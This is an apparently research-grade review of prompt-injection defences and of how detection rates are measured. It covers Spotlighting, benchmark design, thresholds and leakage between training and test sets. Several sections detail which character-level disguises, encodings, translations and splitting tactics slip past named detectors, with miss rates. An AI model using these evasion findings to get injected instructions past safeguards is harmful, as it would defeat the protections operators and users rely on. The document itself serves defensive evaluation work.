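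Erase-and-check can give a narrower guarantee. If the filter recognises an email containing a particular payload, erase-and-check will still recognise it after an attacker adds up to $d$ tokens to disguise it. However, the filter must already detect the plain payload in its surroundings, which is the hard part, and the attacker can choose another payload.

Emails and web pages would also increase the computation needed. Allowing for a block of up to 30 tokens anywhere in a 1,000-token text means nearly 30,000 checks. Some deletions could also create an instruction that nobody wrote. Removing "not" from "do not forward this email" turns a warning into a command, which a filter that looks for commands might flag.

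### Spotlighting

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three versions of a method that marks outside text so that the model can recognise where it came from. The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey instructions in that text.

- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text.
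- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that "Lunch is at noon" becomes "Lunch^is^at^noon".
- Encoding converts the whole text, for instance into Base64, and relies on the model to decode it.

Hines and colleagues recommend against using delimiting alone because an attacker who knows the delimiters can imitate them. For datamarking, they suggest choosing a new random marker for every request.

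They tested Spotlighting on 1,000 artificial documents, all containing variations of one simple attack that told the model to return only a single keyword. The models were the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the older text-davinci-003.

In summarisation with GPT-3.5, the attack succeeded roughly 50–60% of the time without a defence. A system-prompt warning about injections made almost no difference. Delimiters reduced the success rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the task was to answer questions about the document, the attack succeeded 8% of the time against datamarking on GPT-3.5 and 1% on GPT-4, and 1.8% of the time against encoding on GPT-3.5. On GPT-3.5, the abstract's claim of a reduction to below 2% is therefore true for encoding but not for datamarking.

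Hines and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it takes over the task. If the model writes a proper summary and also mentions the keyword, the attack counts as a failure. By this rule, an assistant that summarises the lunch email and then adds the requested remark about penguins might count as safe. The researchers report the same trends with a looser measure that counts any influence on the answer.

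Datamarking didn't reduce GPT-3.5's performance on four language benchmarks, but encoding reduced it severely because the model made decoding mistakes. GPT-4 handled encoded text on most tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. GPT-3.5's zero attack success rate under encoding is therefore weaker evidence for the defence than it looks, because a model that can't reliably decode an email may fail to follow the injected instruction only because it can't read it.

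#### Low attack success can mean the model ignored the text

Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, built a benchmark that distinguishes these cases. In one example, the user asks for all the universities mentioned in a text into which someone has inserted a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that answers "California" has followed the inserted question. One that adds Stanford to the list has treated the question as data, and one that leaves Stanford out has ignored it. An attack success rate counts the last two outcomes as equally good.

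The difference matters for translation or editing, where the user wants the whole text preserved. The most secure defence that Hermon and colleagues tested prevented 99.3% of the inserted questions from taking effect, but the models ignored 26–29% of them altogether. They didn't test Spotlighting or paraphrasing, but their result is still a good reason to measure what happens to the text as well as whether the attack succeeds.

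#### Later evidence on Spotlighting

Hines and colleagues said they didn't fully understand why Spotlighting works. Their best guess was that marking moves outside text into a different region of the model's internal representations, which makes the text easier to separate from instructions.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a test of Spotlighting in which Google's researchers inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. After varying the settings, they concluded that the method works mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, which makes the model less likely to act on them. They expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages. If their explanation is right, Spotlighting is more like retokenisation than a label that tells the model where text came from. The finding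 may not apply to Hines and colleagues' word-by-word marking, which leaves the words intact.

The original attack success rates are also an outdated baseline. Plain injections meant to leak a file rarely worked on recent models in Ye and colleagues' tests, but harmless injections can still work quite often. Without any added defence, GPT-5.4 Mini followed 38% of the inserted questions in Hermon and colleagues' benchmark and Claude Opus 4.6 followed 15%. The fall in attack success from 50% to 3% on GPT-3.5 in 2023 is no guide to how much Spotlighting would help either model.

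## How is a detection rate measured, and what changes it?

To measure a detection rate, a tester has to choose attacks, clean texts and, for most detectors, a threshold. Each of these choices can change the result by tens of percentage points, so a detection rate means little without a description of the test.

### A measurement from start to finish

The 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues is a useful example because later work reused its tasks and attacks. It covers seven language tasks: spotting duplicate sentences, correcting grammar, recognising hate speech, judging whether one sentence follows from another, judging sentiment, recognising spam and summarising. Each task can be the user's task or the injected one, which gives 49 pairings.

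For each task, Liu and colleagues drew 100 texts at random from a public dataset as the user's data, and another 100 as injected data. In their main test, they joined the two using the Combined Attack, which precedes the injected instruction with line breaks, a fake answer to the user's task, and a sentence telling the model to disregard that task. Each pairing of tasks allows 10,000 combinations of texts, and they tested a random 100 of them.

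The clean texts were the user's data without an injection, 100 for each task. The two perplexity detectors also needed a threshold. Liu and colleagues set it so that each detector flagged at most 1% of another 100 clean texts per task, none of which appeared in the test. Choosing the threshold on the test texts would have guaranteed a low false positive rate on them, but that rate might not have held for other texts.

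The last step was counting. The table averages the results over the seven user tasks, with the lowest and highest task in brackets.

| Detector | Injected texts flagged | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | 6% (0–23%) | 2% (0–3%) |
| Perplexity in windows | 20% (1–60%) | 2% (0–4%) |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 100% (100%) | 41% (15–93%) |
| Check that the response is a valid answer | 60% (0–85%) | 3% (0–13%) |
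| Known-answer detection with GPT-4 | 96% (88–100%) | 1% (0–7%) |

The response check has an average detection rate of 60%, but its rate was not close to 60% on any single task. It caught 83–85% of injections when the user's task was a classification, such as spam or not spam, and none when the task was summarising or correcting grammar. A poem is clearly not a valid answer to "Is this spam?", but almost any text could be a summary. The check also fails when the injected task is the same classification as the user's, because the attacker's answer then has the right form. This applies to one of the seven injected tasks (14%), which would account for most of the 15–17% of injections that the check missed on classification tasks.

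The perfect detection rate of the judge, GPT-4, means little because GPT-4 also flagged 41% of clean texts. It had to decide whether a text should be allowed to reach a chatbot, and it rejected 93% of the clean texts from the hate speech task and 83% of those from the spam task. Liu and colleagues suspect that its training made it too cautious. The question was probably also a poor test for injections, since a text can be hateful or spam without containing one.

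Although the threshold was chosen to keep false positives below 1%, the windowed perplexity test flagged 4% of clean texts in the duplicate sentence task. One hundred texts are too few to set such a threshold precisely, because it then depends on the one or two texts with the highest perplexity.

These results are a historical baseline. The models are from 2023, and the benchmark didn't include fine-tuned classifiers.

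### The choice of attacks and tasks

The Combined Attack happened to suit known-answer detection, which made it look clearly better than the other detection methods. Liu and colleagues also tested known-answer detection on four simpler attacks, with sentiment analysis as the injected task throughout.

| What comes before the injected instruction | Average detection rate | Lowest rate for any user task |
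|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 47% |
| A line break or similar character | 100% | 100% |
| A sentence dismissing the user's task | 69% | 23% |
| A fake answer to the user's task | 81% | 14% |

The Combined Attack was generally the best of the five at hijacking GPT-4, but it was not the most demanding test of known-answer detection. This defense raises an alarm only when an injection also hijacks the detection model, and the line breaks apparently helped with that. Testing with only the Combined Attack would have given a detection rate of 96%, compared with 69% for only dismissive sentences.

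*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) proposes a model that receives a label for the source of each token. The paper compares this model with existing defences, including Meta's classifier Prompt Guard, on four separate test sets.

| Test set | User's tasks | Injections missed by Prompt Guard | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | Many kinds | 28.0% | 72.0% |
| Math-Tutor | Mathematics problems | 35.0% | 65.0% |
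| DataSentinel | Classifying and comparing texts | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| PI-Attack | Classifying texts | 53.8% | 46.2% |

Two of these rates are in the review's 60–80% range and two are well below it. Zhang and colleagues give no false positive rates, so it is unclear whether Prompt Guard's threshold was strict or lenient. In their tests, the known-answer detector DataSentinel missed at most 2.3% of the injections in each of the four sets, but it missed 49% in the AgentDojo tests by Shi and colleagues.

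Changing the user's task can reverse which of two detectors does better. Qin and colleagues, who developed BASIS, compared several detectors by AUC, the ranking measure used earlier. When the task was to judge sentiment, Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.77 and Protect AI's classifier had 0.997. When the task was to summarise, Prompt Guard had 0.998 and Protect AI's classifier had 0.89. Qin and colleagues note that the texts to be summarised were longer, which made an injection easier to hide. That may explain why Protect AI's classifier did worse on them, but not why Prompt Guard did better.

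The performance of known-answer detection also depends heavily on which model does the detecting. In the same tests, it had an AUC of 0.98 with Gemma 2, a small Google model, and 0.50, no better than chance, with Qwen3-8B, which kept repeating the secret key whether or not the text contained an injection. Qin and colleagues write that the method measures how susceptible a model is to injection, not whether an injection is present.

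### The mix of attacks

Most test sets contain several kinds of attack, and the overall detection rate depends on their proportions. Suppose an input filter catches exactly 90% of known attacks and 40% of novel ones, the bounds that Geng and colleagues give in their review. If a share $k$ of the test set consists of known attacks, the overall rate is

$$0.9k + 0.4(1-k) = 0.4 + 0.5k$$

The overall detection rate is 60% if known attacks make up 40% of the test set, and 80% if they make up 80%. The same filter could therefore score anywhere in the review's range if testers changed only the mix of attacks. This is just an illustration, and there is no evidence that Geng and colleagues used such a calculation.

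The way a tester averages results from several test sets also changes the detection rate. Munirathinam's pattern rules caught 63% of the attacks in the Liu templates, Garak and InjecAgent combined, but 72% of those attacks came from Garak, where the rules caught the smallest share. Weighting the three sets equally raises the average to 68%. Both averages are legitimate, but neither predicts the rate in a real inbox, where attackers decide the mix of attacks.

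### Leakage between training and test sets

Leakage occurs when developers build a detector using the test attacks or close copies of them, and it causes the test to overstate the detector's performance.

*A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences on a collection of 55 attacks: a rule-based filter, a pipeline in which one model screens the user's input, and a pipeline in which one model checks another's output. All three defences stopped every attack, and Hossain and colleagues conclude that thorough detection matters more than a sophisticated design. But the filter's rules came from patterns in the same 55 attacks, so it would be expected to do well on them. Its perfect score is no evidence that rules work as well as the pipelines on other attacks.

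Leakage is often less obvious. A developer may randomly divide one collection into training and test texts, so that no text appears in both. But if the collection consists of variations on a few templates, the detector has already seen every template in training. This may partly explain why the system by Prakash and colleagues, which was trained on some deepset prompts and tested on others, did so well.

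Zhang and colleagues measured how much better a defence can score when the test set resembles its training data. They fine-tuned ordinary language models to ignore injections, without adding their source labels, and tested them on new texts from the benchmark on which they had based the training data. Attacks on the fine-tuned Mistral-7B succeeded 0.3% of the time on that benchmark and 17.8% of the time on PI-Attack, which the model had not seen in training. These are attack success rates rather than miss rates, but a trained detector can also perform worse on an unfamiliar test set.

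A better method is to keep whole groups of texts out of training. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues did this for an agent that fixes software bugs (*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, 2025). They had 235 bug reports from several code repositories and set aside 52 for development. They kept each repository's reports on the same side of the split, so experience with a repository couldn't help in the final test.

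For a detector, the groups can be types of attack. Qin and colleagues trained BASIS's injection detector on one of six attack types at a time and tested it on all six. The AUC was 1.000 for every pair of training and test attack types, in each of four combinations of task and instruction. This is good evidence that the detector hadn't just memorised one template. But training and testing used the same clean texts and tasks, so the detector could still depend on those.

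Developers can also avoid leakage by testing on collections that other people built. Munirathinam did not use the Liu templates, Garak or InjecAgent to design the pattern rules, and concludes from tests on these collections that pattern matching detects at most 35–45% of subtle indirect injections.

### The threshold

A detector that produces a score doesn't have a single detection rate. If $s(x)$ is the score of text $x$ and $t$ is the threshold, the two rates are

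$$D(t) = P(s(x) > t \mid x \text{ is injected}), \qquad F(t) = P(s(x) > t \mid x \text{ is clean})$$

Plotting $D$ against $F$ for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The next table lists five points on the curve of a hypothetical detector.

| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 55% |
| 0.80 | 5% | 70% |
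| 0.50 | 20% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

All five rows describe the same detector. Its developer could truthfully advertise a detection rate of 30%, 70% or 90%.

The area under this curve is called the AUC. If straight lines join the points, starting from zero on both axes, the AUC is about 0.91. However, 0.76 of that 0.91 comes from thresholds at which the detector would flag more than 20% of clean texts. The part of the curve below a 1% false positive rate contributes only 0.004. A detector could therefore become much better or worse at the thresholds operators would use while its AUC barely changed. This happened between the first and second generations of Prompt Guard in Meta's own test.

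*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) argues that many detectors aren't yet suitable for practical use and introduces a benchmark for training and testing detectors that are. The benchmark includes both conversations and the structured inputs that applications produce, which is important because a clean chat message usually contains an instruction and a clean document often doesn't. The paper also presents a fine-tuned detector and reports that it does significantly better than earlier ones when the false positive rate has to be low.

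A high AUC also doesn't help if the developer sets the wrong threshold. Jia and colleagues tested two detectors, Prompt Guard and Attention Tracker, with the Combined Attack. Attention Tracker checks whether a model's attention has moved from the user's instruction to something in the data. They ran the tests on the tasks from Liu and colleagues and on MMLU-PI, a new set built from multiple-choice exam questions.

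| Detector and test set | AUC | Injected texts flagged | Clean texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, Liu and colleagues' tasks | 0.92 | 100% | 89% |
| Prompt Guard, MMLU-PI | 0.75 | 100% | 84% |
| Attention Tracker, Liu and colleagues' tasks | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker, MMLU-PI | 1.00 | 31% | 0% |

On the exam questions in MMLU-PI, Attention Tracker ranked practically every injected text as more suspicious than every clean one, yet it missed 69% of the injections because its threshold was wrong for those texts. A different threshold would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but an operator can't find the right one without a sample of texts from the new setting.

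Prompt Guard missed no injections in this test but up to 54% in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Different attacks, thresholds or versions of the classifier could explain the difference, but it is hard to tell without the false positive rates.

### The number of attacks

Suppose a detector flags 70 of 100 injected texts. The 100 texts are only a sample of possible attacks, and another sample might have given 65 or 76. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$, it is

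$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 70 hits in 100, the interval is about 60–78%. One modest test of a single detector therefore leaves an uncertainty almost as wide as the review's whole range. Reducing it to two percentage points either way would take about 2,000 attacks.

Some published tests are small. The DataSentinel set used by Zhang and colleagues has 178 texts, but probably only 58 are injections, because nearly all the percentages they report for it are multiples of 1/58. In that case, Prompt Guard's 50% detection rate means it detected 29 injections, with a 95% confidence interval of about 38–62%.

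The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent, which variations on a template are not. If $n$ attacks come in groups of $m$, and $r$ is the correlation between results within a group, the sample is worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent attacks. Take 1,000 attacks made from ten templates, 100 from each, with a correlation of 0.5. They are worth about 20 independent attacks, and an observed rate of 70% then has an interval of about 48–85%. So the number of different attacks usually matters more than the number of texts.

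Earlier tests of StruQ, a defence that fine-tunes the protected model, mainly used a single injected instruction, which asked the model to print one short phrase. Attacks generated with GCG, the automatic search method, succeeded 4% of the time. When Jia and colleagues repeated the test with varied user tasks and injected tasks, GCG attacks succeeded 80% of the time on one benchmark and 88% on the other. They used only 50 and 25 combinations of tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

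### What counts as an attack

Hossain and colleagues describe their evaluation as 400 attack instances with an attack success rate of 0% after defence, but 200 of those runs had no defence. Only 55 attacks succeeded in the undefended runs, with a success rate of 30% in two of the set-ups and 20% in the third. The other 145 failed against the older language models in the test. Direct attempts to override the model's instructions, the largest group in the collection, never worked even without a defence.

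The defences therefore stopped about 55 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This is a good result, but much weaker evidence than stopping 400 out of 400. Even if those 55 were independent, the true failure rate could be about 5%. Hossain and colleagues also state that harmless requests still work normally, but they report no false positive rate, which is needed because a filter that blocked every message would also have cut the attack success rate to 0%.

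Using the review's formula of one minus the attack success rate, the undefended systems would have scored 70–80%.

Zhang and colleagues create a related problem by listing detectors' miss rates in the same column as the attack success rates of other defences. On PI-Attack, the column gives 21.3% with no defence and 53.8% with Prompt Guard, which wrongly suggests that the filter more than doubled the attack success rate. A filter that blocks some texts and leaves the rest unchanged can't make more attacks succeed, so the success rate with Prompt Guard must be 21.3% or lower. The 53.8% is higher because it counts every injection the filter missed, and the model ignored most injections even without a filter.

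Some testers leave out attacks that had no chance to work. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues tested, among other agents, one that shops online. A planted product review tries to stop it from buying the right item, and they count only the cases where the agent bought that item when there was no attack. This is sensible, since otherwise every failure of the agent would look like a successful attack or a successful defence. But the result is hard to compare with a rate calculated over all cases.

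#### Presence and effect

BASIS, described earlier, blocks a text only if it predicts both that an injection is present and that the model will obey it. Its predictions rely on attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. For every head, BASIS adds up the attention on the developer's instruction, $S_{\text{ins}}$, and the attention on the outside data, $S_{\text{data}}$, and calculates

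$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a head puts 0.3 of its attention on the instruction and 0.1 on the data, $\rho$ is 0.75. If an injection draws 0.2 of that attention over to the data, $\rho$ falls to 0.25.

In Qwen3-8B, the classifier that predicts whether an injection is present relies on about ten attention heads per task, while the one that predicts whether the model will obey it typically relies on 100 to 300. The two sets of heads overlap little, so detecting an injection and obeying it seem to be largely separate processes.

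Qin and colleagues ran 500 injections against Qwen3-8B for each of six versions of the developer's instruction, labelled L0 to L5. The user's task was to judge sentiment. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| Version | Injections the model would obey | Of these, blocked by BASIS | Other injections blocked | Share of all 500 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 178 | 170 (96%) | 40 of 322 | 42% |
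| L1 | 265 | 246 (93%) | 21 of 235 | 53% |
| L2 | 43 | 34 (79%) | 42 of 457 | 15% |
| L3 | 50 | 44 (88%) | 28 of 450 | 14% |
| L4 | 0 | – | 1 of 500 | 0.2% |
| L5 | 0 | – | 0 of 500 | 0% |

By the usual definition, BASIS has a detection rate of 42% with L0 and 0% with L5. With L0, it stopped 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. With L5, no attack would have succeeded, so letting them all through was correct.

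Prompt Guard blocked all 500 injections with every version, a detection rate of 100%. But its precision works out at only about 52% in a test where roughly half the texts were clean, so it must have flagged most of the clean texts too.

BASIS's approach carries some risk, because an injection that the model ignores today may work after a model update or a change to the instruction. An operator may also want to know about attempted attacks even if they fail. The ordinary detection rate is more useful in both cases. An operator who mainly wants to avoid refusing legitimate work should care more about the injections that take effect.

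#### Instructions that belong in the text

Labelling an input "injected" can require judgement. *PIShield* (2025) presents a detector that uses a model's internal representations to look for instruction-like content in untrusted data. According to the paper, this can cause false alarms when the data legitimately contain instructions, and the line between harmless and malicious instructions is often ambiguous. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues instead define a prompt injection as any input that makes the model deviate from its task.

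If the lunch email asks recipients to reply by Friday with any allergies, the request is an instruction in untrusted data but not an attack. A detector that looks for instructions will have a high false positive rate on a test set with many clean emails like this, but it may raise almost no false alarms if the clean texts are encyclopedia articles. Two testers could also label the email with the penguin instruction differently, because by the effect-based definition it is an injection for a model that adds the remark and arguably not for a model that ignores it.

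### One million documents

Precision also depends on how common injections are, as the inbox example showed. If a share $\pi$ of documents contains an injection, it is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

Consider a company that scans one million documents, of which 100 contain an injection. Its detector has a detection rate of 70%.

| | 1% false positive rate | 15% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
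| Injections caught | 70 | 70 |
| Injections missed | 30 | 30 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 149,985 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 144 | 1 in 2,144 |
| Time to check all alarms at one minute each | 168 hours | 2,501 hours |

The 15% is the lower end of the range that Geng and colleagues give for input filters. At that rate, checking the alarms would take more than a year of full-time work, and 30 injections would still get through. If the company blocked flagged documents automatically instead, it would lose about 150,000 legitimate ones.

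Even the 1% detector would be hard to use on its own, although it classifies 99% of the documents correctly. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.007%, or seven clean documents in 100,000. As a rule of thumb, a detector that raises no false alarms on $n$ clean texts probably has a false positive rate below $3/n$, so to confirm a rate this low, the company would need to test about 43,000 clean documents without a single false alarm. Liu and colleagues tested their detectors on 700 clean texts, and Jia and colleagues used 900.

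## Why does disguised text get past detectors?

Disguised text gets past a detector when the detector and the protected model process the same characters differently, so that the detector loses the meaning but the model recovers it and may follow the injected instruction. A disguise's success therefore depends on both programs, and a disguise that defeats one detector may not work on another.

Suppose someone writes "penguin" with the Cyrillic letter that looks like an "e". A person wouldn't notice, but a computer stores the two letters as different characters, so a tokeniser splits the altered word differently. The splits below are illustrative because each tokeniser has its own vocabulary.

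| Program | Tokens for the plain word | Tokens for the altered word |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | penguin | p, unknown character, nguin |
| Large language model | penguin | p, Cyrillic е, ng, uin |

Neither program receives the usual token for "penguin". The large model can still work out the word from the rest of the sentence, and because its training data contained plenty of misspellings and mixed alphabets. The classifier learned which tokens tend to appear in attacks, but from a much smaller dataset. If its score depended on the changed word, that score may fall below the threshold.

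Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* and offer much the same explanation for their results. A detector may fail on disguised text that the protected model understands, because developers can train the two on entirely different data.

A disguise can also be too hard for the protected model to read. GPT-3.5 made many mistakes with encoded text in the Spotlighting tests, so an encoded payload would have been a poor attack on it. GPT-4 performed much better. As protected models get better at reading disguised text, attackers can use more disguises, unless detectors improve too.

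### Where each kind of disguise takes effect

Look-alike and invisible characters interfere with pattern matching and tokenisation. A rule that searches for a phrase won't find it if one character differs, and a classifier receives unfamiliar tokens. Some invisible characters can also encode a whole message. If the classifier's tokeniser discards them, the classifier receives only the harmless visible text.

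Extra spaces and misspellings affect the same steps, but they use only ordinary characters, so Unicode normalisation leaves them unchanged. They may also weaken similarity search, because a badly misspelt sentence can have a different embedding from the original.

Encoding text in a format such as Base64 also makes matching fail, but the deeper problem is that the detector may receive every character correctly and still be unable to work out what the text means. Translation causes the same problem if the detector's training data included little of the language. Munirathinam lists non-English attacks among those that regular expressions miss, which is unsurprising when the rules are made of English phrases.

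Some detectors, such as Prompt Guard 2, scan long texts in segments, so splitting an instruction across passages can get it past them. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) points out that no single segment may look malicious, even though the protected model can piece the instruction together from the full text.

Text inside an image may never reach a text detector. Geng and colleagues report that attackers have bypassed text filters by embedding imperceptible instructions in images. An application can run text recognition on images and pass the result to the detector, but the detector then receives only the text the software can recognize. Checking the text in every screenshot and scanned letter also creates more chances for false alarms.

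### How much disguises lower detection rates

Hackett and colleagues applied 12 character-level disguises to 476 prompt injections and tested them on five detectors. They tested a sixth detector, from Nvidia, only on jailbreaks. The table compares the detection rates for plain attacks with the average rates over the 12 disguises.

| Detector | Plain attacks flagged | Disguised injections flagged |
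|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield, a Microsoft service | 59% | 28% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 38% | 23% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 84% | 80% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.8% | 30% |
| Vijil, a fine-tuned encoder | 99% | 12% |

The two detectors with nearly perfect detection rates on plain attacks had the largest drops when the attacks were disguised. A high rate on undisguised text evidently doesn't predict how well a detector handles disguised text.

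The comparison is approximate. The percentages for plain attacks are consistent with a set of 650 prompts, which apparently includes 174 jailbreaks that Hackett and colleagues left out of the disguise test. They tested only attacks, so the table also lacks false positive rates.

The type of disguise mattered as much as the detector.

| Disguise | Injections missed, average of the five detectors |
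|---|---|
| Whole text hidden in invisible characters (two methods) | 90% and 100% |
| Digits in place of letters | 81% |
| Reversed or upside-down text | 79% and 64% |
| Randomly deleted letters | 27% |

The five detectors missed about 24% of plain attacks on average. Disguising the text with look-alike letters, accents, zero-width characters, underlining or full-width letters raised the average miss rate to between 44% and 76% across the injection and jailbreak tests, depending on the method. Deleting letters barely raised it.

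The two methods that hide the whole text did nearly all the damage to version 2 of the Protect AI classifier. Its average miss rate on the other ten disguises works out at about 9% or less. Hackett and colleagues think detectors trained on more varied data generally resist disguises better, which may explain that low rate.

The attack success rates that Hackett and colleagues report are detector miss rates. Disguising a payload can make it harder for the protected model to follow. In an invented example, a detector misses 20% of plain injections and the model follows 30% of those, so 6% succeed. If a disguise raises the miss rate to 90% but the model can follow only 5% of the payloads that get through, only 4.5% succeed. Hackett and colleagues checked whether their disguised prompts still worked, but they write that the question needs more rigorous measurement. The 100% miss rate for one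 way of hiding text therefore doesn't mean that every such attack would take over a model.

#### A newer test with milder disguises

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested current detectors on 405 injections disguised with digits in place of letters, look-alike characters or zero-width characters. The table gives each detector's detection rate on these injections, its rate on all injections in the main English test, and the share of 1,472 harmless texts on security and related topics that it flagged.

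| Detector | Disguised injections flagged | All injections flagged | Harmless security texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 91% | 86% | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI, another fine-tuned classifier | 97% | 94% | 80% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 32% | 37% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 48% | 42% | 18% |

None of the four detectors did much worse on the disguised injections, and three did slightly better. Prompt Guard 2 missed most of them, but it also missed most injections in the main test, so the disguise probably wasn't the main reason. The main reason may be its narrow definition of an attack, which requires an explicit override attempt.

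This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because Shire and Kim used only three kinds of disguise, replaced letters with digits only in keywords, and didn't compare each disguised injection with its plain version. DeBERTa-PI also flagged 80% of the harmless security texts, so its 97% is less impressive than it looks.

#### Translation and splitting

Translation doesn't always work as a disguise. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents a small detector for Russian and English and compares it with 14 others on 4,417 prompt injections in both languages. Nine of those 14 caught more of the Russian versions than the English ones. The three Llama Guard models, Meta's detectors for harmful content, did worse in Russian by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points, with the largest drop from 66% to 53%.

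The nine detectors may just flag Russian text more readily, and this collection can't be used to check because it contains no clean texts. Russian also has plenty of training data, and the results could be much worse for a language with less.

There is less evidence on splitting, and it comes from harmful requests, not injections. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a detector that classifies embeddings. At its normal threshold of 0.25, it flagged all 100 harmful requests in Base64 but none of 60 that an attack method had broken into parts. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 but is likely to cause more false alarms on clean text.

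### What the remedies recover and what they cost

#### Normalising first

The cleaning steps described earlier can undo many disguises made of look-alike or invisible characters. The detector and the protected model should both receive the cleaned text. If a filter strips invisible characters only from the detector's copy, a payload hidden in them disappears from that copy but still reaches the model.

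Removing or flagging hidden characters causes problems mainly in languages other than English. According to *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes software for cleaning scanned book text, zero-width spaces mark possible word and line breaks in Thai, Khmer, Burmese and Japanese. Removing them leaves the visible text intact but loses those breaks, while treating them as suspicious would cause false alarms on ordinary Thai documents. The software uses its stronger normalisation only to find duplicate passages and never stores the result, because it loses information.

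Normalisation does nothing about encodings, translation or splitting, and a spelling corrector that repaired misspelt instructions would also alter names and code.

#### Decoding recursively

Decoding suspicious passages layer by layer recovers text written in standard encodings, so the detector does not have to decode it.

Each decoded string is another text that the detector could wrongly flag. Suppose a source code file contains 30 strings that look encoded, and the detector raises a false alarm on 0.1% of decoded strings. If the errors are independent, the file has about a 3% chance of a false alarm from these strings alone. This would affect code, security logs and digitally signed emails most.

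Decoding also works only for schemes that the filter's developer anticipated. An attacker may invent a new cipher, and a capable model might decode it from context.

#### Training on disguised examples

Shire and Kim trained three detectors on data that included all three kinds of disguise in their test. These detectors caught 97–99% of the disguised injections but also flagged 38–47% of the harmless security texts. Shire and Kim suspect that the detectors learned to react to vocabulary and sentence structures that attacks share with ordinary writing about security, so the disguised examples may not have caused the false positives.

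Oblakov and colleagues added disguises to both the harmful and harmless examples used to train a detector, so that a disguise alone wouldn't indicate an attack. They then tested the detector on 450 harmless and 345 harmful Russian requests, first plain and then with eight disguises. Most of the harmful requests were probably not injections, but recognising disguised text is the same problem in both cases.

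| | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests flagged | 5.3% | 13.9% |
| Harmful requests missed | 4.1% | 12.3% |

Even after this training, disguises roughly tripled both kinds of error. The disguise that caused the most false alarms imitated text typed with the keyboard set to the wrong language, which people do by accident. The detector flagged 26% of harmless requests in this form.

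An earlier version of the detector was trained on a slightly different form of the same disguise, in which a few letters became other characters, and it missed 67.5% of harmful requests in the test form. After Oblakov and colleagues corrected the mismatch and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. They made several changes at once, so the letter mismatch may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the result suggests that a detector trained on one form of a disguise may fail on a similar one.

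Over six rounds of new training data and one change to the training objective, the detector repeatedly caught more disguised harmful requests but raised more false alarms on disguised harmless ones, or raised fewer false alarms but missed more harmful requests. The detector has only 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger model might have avoided this trade-off, but Oblakov and colleagues didn't test one.

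#### Flagging the disguise itself

A detector can also treat the disguise as the warning sign, without trying to read the hidden instruction. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) does this by counting characters per token. Tokenisers have single tokens for common words and word parts, but usually split encoded text into much shorter pieces.

In one example, a 613-character English passage takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a simple cipher shifts every letter along the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The best threshold for that tokeniser was 2.92 characters per token, so the filter flags the enciphered passage and passes the original.

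Zychlinski and Kainan tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each, including Base64, reversed text and text with digits substituted for letters. Accuracy was above 99% for each disguise with each of four tokenisers. The method adds almost no computation, because the application has to tokenise the text anyway. They propose checking a few tokens at a time to find a disguised passage inside a longer text, much as windowed perplexity does.

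The method became far less reliable when the clean texts were in languages such as Chinese and Arabic, because some of these, like disguised text, have few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore identify such texts by the distinctive way GPT-2's tokeniser handles their scripts, and treat them separately. But they don't test disguised Chinese or Arabic, so an attacker might be able to evade detection by using those languages.

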